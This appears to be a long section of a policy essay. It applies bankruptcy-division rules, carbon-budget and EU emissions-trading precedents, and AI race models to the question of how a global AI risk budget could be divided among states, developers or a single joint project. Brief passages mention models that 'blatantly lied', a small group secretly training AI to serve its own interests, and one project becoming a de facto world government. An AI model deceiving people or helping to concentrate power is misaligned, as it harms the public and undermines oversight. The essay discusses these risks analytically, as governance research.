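| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full payment of small claims | No | Yes | No | No |
| Same treatment of awards and losses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Claims above the budget don't count | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Merging never pays | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the budget is at most half of claims |
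| Splitting never pays | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the budget is at least half of claims |

Equal treatment of equals is a weak requirement here because it concerns only the size of the claims. If B and D both asked for 60 units, every rule in the table would give them the same share, even though B has twelve times as many users.

Consistency means that when some claimants take their shares and leave, applying the rule again to the others doesn't change their shares. Under equal awards, D can leave with its 10 units, and A, B and C will still get 30 each from the remaining 90. This could help negotiators who settle with one state at a time, since no remaining group can gain by asking for the same rule to be applied again. Some plausible rules are not consistent. Thomson notes that this is true of the rule under which claimants arrive in random order, each takes its full claim until nothing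 is left, and the results are averaged over all possible orders.

The principle that protects small claims grants a claim in full if the budget could cover all claims after the larger ones were cut to its size. Cutting the larger claims to the size of C's gives 30, 30, 30 and 10, which the budget of 100 can just cover, so C should receive its full 30. The rationale is that C did not cause the shortage, and small creditors may also be less able to absorb a loss. The case is weaker for AI, because 10 units endanger the world equally whether they belong to D or to A.

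A milder principle guarantees each of n claimants at least 1/n of its claim, or 1/n of the budget if its claim exceeds the budget. With a budget of 20, D would be guaranteed 2.5 units. Equal awards and the Talmud rule would each give D 5 units, proportional division would give it 1, and equal losses would give it none.

Treating awards and losses alike matters because diplomats might negotiate over how much risk to permit or how much to cut. With a budget of 100 units, the equal-awards rule permits 30, 30, 30 and 10, while the equal-losses rule cuts the same amounts. "Share equally" therefore favours D in talks about permission and A in talks about cuts. The Talmud and proportional rules give the same result either way. Any rule with this symmetry must award half of each claim when the budget is half the total claimed. The amount available then equals the amount missing, so a developer with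 claim c must receive a share x equal to its loss, c − x, which makes x = c/2.

### Splitting and merging claims

Under proportional division, A gains nothing by splitting into two firms that claim 50 units each. Each firm gets 25 units, so the owners still have 50. This is because the rule grants the same fraction of every unit claimed, whoever claims it.

Under equal awards, A's two firms get 22.5 units each, which raises their owners' total from 30 to 45. A regulator using this rule would need the same strict test of common control that plain equal division requires.

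Under equal losses, A would lose by splitting, because its two firms would get 55 units together instead of 70. B and C would gain by merging, because a combined claim of 90 units gets 45, compared with 30 for their separate claims. Under the Talmud rule, claimants can gain by splitting below the halfway point and by merging above it. At a ceiling of 60, splitting in two raises A's total from 20 units to 27.5. At 150, merging raises the total for B and C from 60 to 67.5.

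De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proved that proportional division is the only rule under which claimants cannot gain by merging or splitting their claims. Such manoeuvres are realistic, since a bank can transfer part of its claim to a subsidiary. But proportional division disadvantages latecomers, because it gives A ten times as much as D.

### The rules applied to carbon

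Giménez-Gómez, Teixidó-Figueras and Vilella (2016), in *The global carbon budget*, applied all four rules to climate change. They divided the carbon dioxide the world could emit between 2000 and 2050 among four regions. They assumed that each region would claim as much as it could, and took its claim from the most carbon-intensive scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. They compared the total claims of 2,736 billion tonnes with budgets of 1,440 billion, 1,000 billion and 745 billion tonnes, which carry a 50 percent, 25 percent and roughly zero chance, respectively, of exceeding 2°C of warming.

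These are their results for the middle budget, in billions of tonnes:

| Region | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1,049 | 383 | 250 | 570 | 283 |
| OECD (members in 1990) | 768 | 281 | 250 | 290 | 283 |
| Africa and Latin America | 619 | 226 | 250 | 140 | 283 |
| Economies in transition | 300 | 110 | 250 | 0 | 150 |

The equal-losses rule gave the economies in transition, mostly former communist countries, nothing under all three budgets. Giménez-Gómez and colleagues reject that outcome as unworkable on ethical and economic grounds. They recommend the Talmud rule, the only one of the four that satisfies all seven of their principles. One of these principles requires that each claimant get at least what would be left if the others received their full claims.

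Their recommendation depends heavily on which principles are listed, because four of the seven are enough to single out the Talmud rule. None of the seven concerns population, poverty or responsibility for past emissions. Under the recommended rule, Asia, with more than 3 billion people in 2000, gets as much as the OECD countries, which had fewer than a billion. Asia, Africa and Latin America together get 57 percent of the budget, less than the 61 percent they would get under proportional division, although Giménez-Gómez and colleagues conclude that the result favours developing countries.

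Giménez-Gómez and colleagues also suggest that consistency keeps a division valid when a region breaks up. That conflicts with de Frutos's proof, because the Talmud rule is consistent but still rewards splitting. With the middle budget, if the OECD countries split into two blocs with equal claims, they would together get 384 billion tonnes instead of 283 billion.

More attractively, their approach doesn't require countries to agree on why anyone deserves a share. One can base its claim on population and another on past emissions, and the rule then reconciles the two. For AI, this would let X and Z accept the same procedure without settling their moral dispute, but it would also leave each free to choose a very large claim.

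### When claimants choose their claims

A creditor's claim usually rests on a contract that states how much the debtor owes. A developer's claim is only a request, and the developer can raise it overnight. Suppose A asks for 1,000 units instead of 100:

| Rule | A's share if it claims 100 | A's share if it claims 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 90.9 |
| Equal awards | 30 | 30 |
| Equal losses | 70 | 100 |
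| Talmud | 50 | 50 |

Equal awards and the Talmud rule ignore the part of a claim that exceeds the whole budget, so A gains nothing from its exaggeration. Smaller developers can still gain by exaggerating. Under equal awards, D could get 25 units by claiming 30 instead of 10. Under the Talmud rule, B could get 40 instead of 30 by claiming 100 instead of 60, and the extra 10 would all come from A.

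*A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems* (Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus, 2012) analyses what happens when claimants choose their own claims and nobody can easily test them. For a broad class of rules that includes these four, it shows that claims escalate and every equilibrium ends in equal division. In the worked case, all four developers would claim 100 units and get 25 each under any of the four rules.

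Courts discourage false claims by demanding evidence and punishing fraud, but honest claimants must also pay for evidence. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) worked out which costs would make honesty a claimant's best strategy under each rule. Claimants must always gain at least as much from each true unit of their claim as it costs to prove, and must never gain more from a false unit than it costs them.

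The equal awards rule fails the first test if proof costs anything. A gets 30 units whether it claims 100 or 40, so it would save money by proving only 30. Proportional division fails because a claimant that already accounts for nearly all the claims gains almost nothing from one more unit. The equal losses rule also fails with three or more claimants, because a small claimant may get nothing even after proving its whole claim.

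A variant of the Talmud rule keeps claims honest over the widest range of proof costs. It switches from sharing gains to sharing losses when the budget reaches 1/n of all claims, where n is the number of claimants, instead of half. With four developers, claims stay honest if proving an honest unit costs at most a quarter of its value and proving a false one costs at least three-quarters. At the earlier price of $120 million a unit, those limits are $30 million and $90 million. If each honest unit cost $30 million to prove, proving all 200 would cost $6 billion, half of what the budget is worth.

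This rule would give A 65 units, B 25, C 7.5 and D 2.5. It is good at getting claimants to make honest claims, but it favours the largest claimant more than any of the four main rules except equal losses. The analysis by Zumer and colleagues also assumes that every claimant has a true entitlement that a court could in principle discover. An auditor could check how much risk A's plans involve, but that would not establish how much risk A is entitled to create.

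### Capping the claims

A regulator could cap each developer's claim instead of relying on what developers request. One possible cap is need, meaning the units required to keep running services that people depend on. Suppose this allows A 40 units, B 25, C 20 and D 10. The claims then total 95, so every developer gets its full claim, 5 units go unused and the choice of rule no longer matters. Developers would instead dispute the definition of need. A would try to classify its most profitable products as essential, and D could hardly claim to need units for services it has not yet launched.

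A cap based on benefit would count only uses that yield enough good per unit of risk. In the earlier table of five uses, a minimum benefit of 2 per unit excludes B's open release of a model and leaves claims of 100 for A, 0 for B, 30 for C and 10 for D. Equal awards then gives A 60 units, C 30 and D 10, which happens to be the division that maximised total benefit. The Talmud rule gives A 80, C 15 and D 5. Excluding B's claim raises A's share by 30 units under either rule, so A would have a strong incentive to persuade the regulator that B's work has little value.

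Benchmarks are easier to calculate, but capping a developer's claim can increase its share. Suppose no developer may claim more than 8 units per 100 million users. The claims fall to 80, 48, 28 and 4, or 160 in total. A's claim has shrunk by a fifth, but its share under the Talmud rule rises from 50 units to 58. This is because the budget now exceeds half of all claims, so the rule starts to share losses equally, which favors the largest claimant. Under equal awards, A's share also rises, from 30 units to 34, because C and D can no longer claim as much. Under proportional division, A's share stays at 50. A regulator should therefore calculate the final shares before adopting a cap.

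### Claims that may be void

Even a modest, well-documented claim may have no moral force. Creditors in a bankruptcy can all have valid claims, because the debtor promised each of them money. The people of Z promised A nothing, and A's past risk-taking gave it no right to endanger them. If A has no right to impose the risk, it is not entitled to any of the budget, but dividing the budget in proportion to claims still gives it half.

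One response is to reject invalid claims before dividing anything, as a court would reject a forged debt. The regulator could refuse to count units for any project that fails a basic safety test. In *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, O'Neill objects to the common view that rights cannot truly conflict, so that one of the claims must be a mistake, because it leads to extreme outcomes in which some parties get nothing. This objection is a good reason to compromise among heirs to whom someone promised too much, but a weaker one to compromise with a developer whose project would endanger everyone, because getting nothing may be the right outcome for that project.

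Rejecting a claim does not by itself make anyone safer. If A's claim to 100 units is rejected, the remaining claims of 60, 30 and 10 add up to exactly 100, so B, C and D get everything they asked for and the world still bears 100 units of risk. This happens because the rules require the shares to use up the whole amount. That requirement makes sense for a bankrupt estate, where unpaid money helps no creditor, but everyone benefits when part of a risk budget goes unused.

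The regulator could drop that requirement, or let people who bear the risk make claims too. Suppose State Z joins the four developers as a claimant and claims all 100 units in order to leave them unused. Proportional division would give Z 33.3 units and lower the world's risk to 66.7. Equal awards would give it 22.5, the Talmud rule 26.7 and equal losses 46.7. Z could inflate its claim as easily as a developer could, and other states could add similar claims until little remained for anyone to use.

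## Should states receive shares first and divide them among firms?

In a two-level system, a treaty divides the risk budget among states, and each state licenses its developers to use units of risk from its share. The alternative is direct allocation, in which an international regulator gives units to developers regardless of what their governments prefer.

If states receive shares first, they can agree on one principle among themselves and apply another at home. Suppose the treaty divides the budget by population and each government then grandfathers its share. X splits its 5 units by past risk, giving A 3 and B 2. C is Y's only developer and gets all 17.5. D has no past risk, but it is the only applicant in Z, so Z gives it the 10 units it wants and has 67.5 left over.

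| Treaty divides by | States divide by | A | B | C | D | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Past risk | 3 | 2 | 17.5 | 10 | 67.5 |
| Population | Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 67.5 |
| Half population, half past risk | Past risk | 26.5 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| Past risk | Past risk | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |

Grandfathering at both levels gives the same result as grandfathering among developers directly. The treaty's rule matters far more to the incumbents than the domestic rule. If X switches to equal shares domestically, half a unit moves from A to B, but if the treaty switches from population to past risk, X gains 78.3 units. The domestic rule matters more to a newcomer in X, which would get nothing under grandfathering and 1.7 units under equal division.

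Dividing the budget among states first and then among firms can treat similar companies very differently. In the first row, A has 0.3 units per 100 million users and D has 20. A direct rule could apply one standard to both, but the international regulator would then need power over A that only X has. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the US government caused two of the country's most capable AI models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says the government already has a standing veto over which models reach the market. An international regulator would probably have to ask X to enforce its decisions, so X's consent matters under either system.

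### Waste or safety margin

Under population shares, the world would use 32.5 of its 100 units, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 31,000. But many users would lose access. At its past rate of risk, A could serve only 33 million of its billion users with 3 units.

Whether the idle units are a waste depends on why the ceiling was set at 100. If the world chose 100 units because the benefits of AI justify that much risk, leaving two-thirds unused gives up useful services. If 100 units is the most risk anyone should tolerate, running less is a gain, and nobody has a duty to use the rest. Idle units also protect against underestimates. If X reported 5 units but its developers created 72.5, the total would still not exceed 100.

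Lending all 67.5 spare units would raise the total to 100 and remove the margin. Even with one-year loans, Z might find it hard to take the units back once A had data centres and customers that depended on them. A treaty could limit the danger by cancelling one spare unit for every two lent. Z could then lend 45 units, the other 22.5 would be cancelled, and the total would rise to 77.5.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, created a similar surplus. It gave each industrialised country with a target a tradable "assigned amount" of emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and promised an 8 percent cut received 92 million tonnes a year. Russia and Ukraine received targets equal to their 1990 emissions, but their emissions had since collapsed along with Soviet industry. Critics called their surplus "hot air" because selling it let the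 buyer emit more without the seller cutting anything. Z's surplus would have a better justification, but lending it would raise total risk in the same way.

### How European governments used the power to allocate

The Kyoto Protocol set a joint target of an 8 percent cut in emissions for the 15 countries then in the European Union. They divided it among themselves into national targets that ranged from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent increase for Portugal, according to the European Communities' *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009). Each government then had to divide allowances among its own power stations and factories.

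The closest precedent for a two-level risk budget is the EU carbon market in its first two periods, 2005 to 2007 and 2008 to 2012. Each government wrote a national allocation plan that set its country's total and each plant's allowances, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the plans. The EU had no separate ceiling, so its cap was the sum of the national totals.

Governments issued allowances for 6,542 million tonnes in the first period, while plants emitted 6,093 million, according to the National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009). That was about 7 percent more allowances than plants used. Extra allowances helped the issuing country's own firms but weakened the cap for everyone.

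Governments were especially generous to industries with foreign competitors. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) found in the first year's data that power companies, which seldom compete with distant rivals, had slightly too few allowances overall. Every industrial sector had a surplus, which exceeded 15 percent of allowances in ceramics, steel and paper. The British government made power companies responsible for the whole national cut and gave other industries enough allowances to cover their expected emissions.

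The differences between countries were even larger. Lithuanian plants received twice as many allowances as they used. British plants received 206 million allowances but emitted 242.5 million tonnes. Covering that gap at €20 an allowance would cost about €730 million, much of it payable to firms whose governments had allocated allowances more generously.

A plant that cuts its emissions also has allowances left over, so a surplus alone does not prove favouritism. Ellerman and Buchner therefore divided each country's net surplus by the combined surplus of the plants that had one. A ratio near 1 means that hardly any plant ran short, which is hard to explain by cuts at a few plants. Lithuania's ratio was 1.0. Ellerman and Buchner put the likely excess in 2005 at no more than about 100 million allowances, or 5 percent. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the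 Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, likewise concluded that governments had over-allocated and that companies had also made real cuts.

Part of the excess arose because few governments had reliable emissions records for individual plants. They relied on figures volunteered by companies, which had reason to choose high estimates when they were unsure. When governments began publishing verified emissions in April 2006, the price of an allowance fell from €29.20 to €13.35 within a week.

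The second round of plans is harder to excuse, because governments had verified emissions figures by then. *Emissions Trading in Europe* (2008) reports that they asked for 2,325 million tonnes a year and the Commission allowed 2,081 million. Latvia's plants had emitted 2.9 million tonnes in 2005, but its government asked for 7.7 million and got 3.4 million. Rapid growth in eastern economies justified some of the extra, but hardly that much.

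### Why the EU replaced the national plans

Central review helped. The Commission cut the first plans by 290 million allowances over three years, or about 97 million a year, which was about half of the original excess if Ellerman and Buchner's estimate is right. The governments' plans for the second period would have let emissions rise 3.2 percent above the 2005 level, but the Commission's cuts turned that into a 6.5 percent reduction.

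Poland and six other countries sued. In 2009 an EU court annulled the Commission's decisions on Poland and Estonia, because the Commission could reject a plan but not impose its own total. The EU's highest court upheld that ruling in 2012. A treaty that lets an international body review national decisions therefore needs to specify whether that body can replace them with its own.

By then the EU had agreed to abandon the plans. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) argued that national caps could not guarantee that the EU would meet its climate targets. Questions and answers reproduced in EUbusiness' *Commission proposal to revise the EU Emissions Trading System* (2008) added that the plans encouraged each government "to favour its own industry". Since 2013 the EU has had common rules for free allowances and a single cap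 for large plants, which at first fell by 1.74 percent a year.

Governments kept much of the money, however. They auctioned the allowances that plants did not receive for free. Of the rights to auction these allowances, 88 percent were distributed according to 2005 emissions and 10 percent went to poorer members. The risk auction described earlier would likewise separate who gets the units from who gets the money. If states received the $12 billion in proceeds by population, Z would get $9.3 billion but could no longer leave units unused.

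The EU's experience applies only partly, because a risk budget starts with a fixed total. State X cannot enlarge the budget by asking for more, but it can undercount its developers' risk. It would gain the taxes and jobs that come with every uncounted unit of risk, while its people would make up only 5 percent of those endangered. Governments would probably favour their own firms when estimating risk, and outsiders cannot check those estimates against fuel records, as they can with carbon emissions.

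The EU still sets national targets for emissions from transport, buildings, farming and waste. Its Effort Sharing Regulation requires a combined cut of 40 percent between 2005 and 2030, up from 30 percent before a 2023 amendment, with richer countries generally making larger cuts. National targets make sense for these sources because they include millions of cars, homes and farms, which governments can reach through taxes and building codes. The carbon market covers about 11,000 large plants. Frontier AI has far fewer developers than that, so one regulator could deal with them all. The better argument for giving shares to states first is that states have the power to enforce limits on firms.

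### Which state should answer for a developer

A company may have its headquarters in one state, train its models in a second and sell them in a third. Suppose company A creates 30 units of risk. Its headquarters are in state X and its computers are in state Y, while 10 percent of its users are in X, 30 percent in Y and 60 percent in state Z.

| Basis | Charged to X (share 5) | Charged to Y (share 17.5) | Charged to Z (share 77.5) |
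|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Location of computers | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Place of use | 3 | 9 | 18 |

Considered alone, A's work fits within the states' population shares only if the treaty counts risk where the AI is used. All states must also count the same way. If X counted by the location of computers and Y by the location of headquarters, each would assign A to the other, and no state would count A's 30 units.

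Headquarters is the simplest basis, and the home state usually has the most control over a company. The location of computers is easier for outsiders to check, but a developer can spread one training run across several countries and then copy the finished model anywhere. Place of use would give Z a say over whether A may sell there. It would also count a dangerous model as harmless if A used it only internally. In addition, a user in Z can cause a catastrophe that kills people in X.

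European aviation offers a precedent for counting by place of use. From 2012, the EU's carbon market was to cover flights to and from European airports, whatever the airline's nationality. An EU regulation listed by the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP, 2022) assigned each airline a single government to deal with. One supervisor per company would suit AI too, because A would not have to answer to dozens of regulators with different estimates of its risk. But the United States and China objected to Europe charging their airlines for long flights mostly outside its airspace, and the EU limited the scheme to flights within Europe. X might similarly object if Z charged A for risks that arise in X.

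### National champions and lenient states

A government that owns C, or depends on A for its defence, has reason to underestimate the risk that company creates. An article in the American law and policy journal Just Security argues that the US government has come to depend on an AI company it is openly at odds with, while declining to regulate the most powerful labs. Inspectors from other states would be more willing to report bad news about C, though they might exaggerate it to help their own countries' companies. Y could also give C all 17.5 units every year and never license a domestic rival.

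If headquarters determines which state is responsible, A has a strong reason to leave X, where it has 3 units, for Z, which has 67.5 unused. If A moves, Z licenses it for all 67.5, and B takes over A's old units, the world's total rises from 32.5 to 100 without anyone breaking the treaty. Z might also supervise A lightly to attract its taxes and jobs.

A move to a state outside the treaty would be worse, since no ceiling would apply there. Risk can also shift abroad without any company moving. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if only American developers slowed down, the danger would come from Chinese models instead. Moving a frontier developer is harder than re-registering a ship, because the developer needs enormous data centres and scarce staff, and X could forbid it to take its models abroad. A treaty could also count a developer's risk against its former home state's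 share for five years after it leaves. This would remove A's incentive to move, but the rule would also affect companies that move for legitimate reasons.

### Making developers answer for one another

Developers may notice a rival's carelessness before any government does. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes giving them a financial reason to act on it. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. Regulators would estimate that riskiness from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement when an insurer fails.

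Friedman expects companies to monitor one another in response, agree on audits and share safety tools. A company may take more risk if others will pay for the damage, and his main answer is to make the company at fault spend everything it has first. He also suggests treating rivals' contributions as loans that it must repay. He points out that companies already leave the public with whatever damage they cannot pay for, so his scheme moves that cost to companies that can act to reduce it.

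The amount each developer owes would depend heavily on the formula for riskiness. If A caused $100 billion more damage than it could pay for, and regulators measured riskiness by the units each developer was using under population shares, C would owe $59 billion, D $34 billion and B only $7 billion. D, Z's single small developer, would pay about five times as much as B, A's closest competitor. Friedman's formula would charge B more, which has twelve times as many users as D and presumably more revenue.

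Shared liability is also limited by what developers can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than frontier developers could pay together. A court in one state would also struggle to collect from a developer in another.

A two-level risk budget creates a smaller version of the same incentive without a court. If A uses 4 of X's 5 units, B has only 1 left, so B has reason to report A. But if X's officials undercount the risk from both companies, both gain and may prefer to stay quiet.

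### What one state can check about another

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Each country would still want to know that the other was complying. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can limit frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

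The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists what states might verify without exposing company secrets, including the properties of a training run, a developer's safety tests and computing capacity, and how people use the finished model. None of these is a probability of catastrophe. Y could confirm that A had trained with 10²⁵ operations and passed a set of tests, and still dispute whether that amounted to 3 units or 30. A treaty could avoid that dispute by limiting computing instead, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does.

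Limits on training are also the easiest to monitor. An article in the defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that a treaty could require their owners to hand over logs. Chips might eventually provide proof of how they were used without revealing the secret details of the training. The article adds that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. An AI treaty could easily have a similar gap, covering large training runs but not what developers do in private with models they have already trained.

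## Should the whole budget go to one joint project?

The alternative to dividing the budget is to give all 100 units to one project that many states control together, and to forbid frontier work everywhere else. A, B, C and D would have to close their frontier operations, sell them to the project or work for it under contract. States would still have to agree on who votes in the project and who receives its profits.

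Giving the whole budget to one joint project is most attractive if frontier development carries a large minimum risk. If the budget is 100 units and each developer creates 20 units of risk just by having a frontier model, four developers use up 80 and have only 20 left between them for serving customers. A joint project with one model would have 80 left.

### Three designs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) Nobody else could train a model with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, and member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no connection to the internet. It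 would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as the best existing models. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium as the world's only AGI project, protected from racing by a global cap on computing.

Any state could join, and the United States and China might champion the project. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to share the benefits equitably, but they give no voting rule and do not discuss whether the ban is politically feasible. They acknowledge that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they suggest that many states join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then face risks from a laboratory they could not inspect closely.

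CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more familiar model. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Each has one vote on its council and pays roughly in proportion to national income. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 article from the news site Euractiv, which reported that the president of the European Commission had signaled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI".

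Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers a commercial precedent. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up a joint satellite company in 1964. Members invested money, paid for the service and received a return. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system for its first 15 years and hired other firms to build the satellites. An AI version could hire an existing developer. If it hired A, A would do all the world's frontier work, a larger share than any other rule gives it.

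### When one project is safer than four

Suppose four independent projects each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent, so a single joint project is safer only if its risk is below 3.9 percent. If it takes over the work of all four and its risk grows in proportion, its risk is about 4 percent, which is no improvement. Merging reduces the risk only if the joint project keeps fewer dangerous models, does less work or takes more care.

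| Assumption about the four projects | Their combined risk | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% each | 3.9% | |
| Racing doubles each project's risk | 7.8% | One project |
| Half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 2.5% | Several projects |
| All of it comes from a shared flaw | 1% | Several projects |

The case for merging is weaker if projects share flaws, because four projects that fail together are no more dangerous than one. Developers train similar models with similar methods, so they probably share some flaws.

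Another argument for several projects is that a joint project would lose the scrutiny of rivals, which would raise its own risk. If a project would run a 1 percent risk when rivals examine its work, and that scrutiny prevents half of all catastrophes, its risk without rivals is 2 percent, still below the 3.9 percent for several projects. Rivals would have to prevent about three-quarters of catastrophes to cancel the advantage of having one project. A joint project could also replace some of the lost scrutiny by using separate internal teams. At CERN, two teams running separate large detectors independently found the Higgs boson in 2012.

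These comparisons matter less if the ceiling holds, since either arrangement then creates at most 100 units. One project might still be easier to keep below the ceiling, because inspectors would have only one set of managers to watch.

In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a commenter compared each project to a draw from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs, and argued that more projects mean more draws, and one bad draw might destroy everyone. A defender of having several projects replied that a single responsible laboratory might find a way to make AI safe and share it, or produce convincing evidence that standard training is dangerous. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets. After companies released models that blatantly lied and customers used them anyway, the defender became more worried about racing, but still thought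 two projects were probably better than one or six.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can lead teams to neglect safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

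Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it wins one race in n anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/n in extra disasters. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With four teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster from their formulas, again with µ = 2 and e = 1:

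| Teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

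In this model of a race, information about rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Public scores of each company's AI capabilities could therefore do harm in the model, which does not cover information about safety.

Reducing enmity can help about as much as reducing the number of teams. If four teams know only their own capability, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 36 percent, while merging the four teams into two lowers it to 33 percent. Rivals could reduce enmity without merging by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study such an agreement.

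The model provides little evidence about whether one project would be safe. A team with no rival has no reason to cut corners, and the model assumes that a team taking full precautions never causes a disaster. But nobody knows how to make a frontier AI system completely safe, so a monopoly could cause a catastrophe even if it took every precaution it could.

### What later work changed

Later models replaced the single choice of safety level with a race over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers decide in each round whether to follow precautions or skip them and move faster. The model assumes that only developers that skip precautions bear the danger, which is more realistic for a failed product than for a global catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that outsiders discover unsafe work and customers then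 reject the product, which gives developers a reason to be careful even though they still have rivals.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a two-player race. Unsafe moves earned more and sped up progress, but they made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. Players took more risks when they were behind. If companies behave similarly, the greatest danger in a race may come from the company in second or third place. A merger would bring that company into the same project as the leader. However, the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence about how executives would treat a danger to everyone.

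The economist Li Gan, whose model of one AI lab appeared earlier, has since modelled several labs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits, but each lab keeps any commercial advantage it gains by arriving early. The table covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

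| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's baseline assumes that the total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so the differences come entirely from racing. A single lab would choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule, because it would have no rivals and would bear the whole hazard itself. The figures of 18 months and 75 percent for three racing labs are illustrative inputs from Gan's earlier model, and Gan sets the strength of competition to reproduce them.

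Gan's common rule achieves as much as a merger without closing any lab. In the model, labs also slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes its findings immediately, since none can then get ahead. That would be harder to do safely in practice, because the findings would also reach foreign rivals.

Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. This model complicates the earlier result about information. Secrecy may calm a race between teams with no agreement, but teams that have agreed to slow down need to know that their rivals are complying.

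### Power in one place

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the American developers into one national project. It tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. There would be no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing or a reason to sell their best systems widely. A small group might secretly train AI to serve its own interests, and fewer outsiders could detect this. Close ties to the government would remove another check and make a coup easier.

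A joint project could have rules against abusing its power, but it might ignore them once it became powerful enough, whereas competitors can limit one another even without rules. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. If the budget counts only events that kill a million people, concentrating power in one project might reduce the measured risk while creating a danger the budget doesn't cover.

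A joint project's effect on racing is uncertain. An American project would end racing between American companies, but China might respond by speeding up. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and time to pause, but bureaucracy might use up that lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A project that includes both countries would avoid this danger, though either might keep a secret programme.

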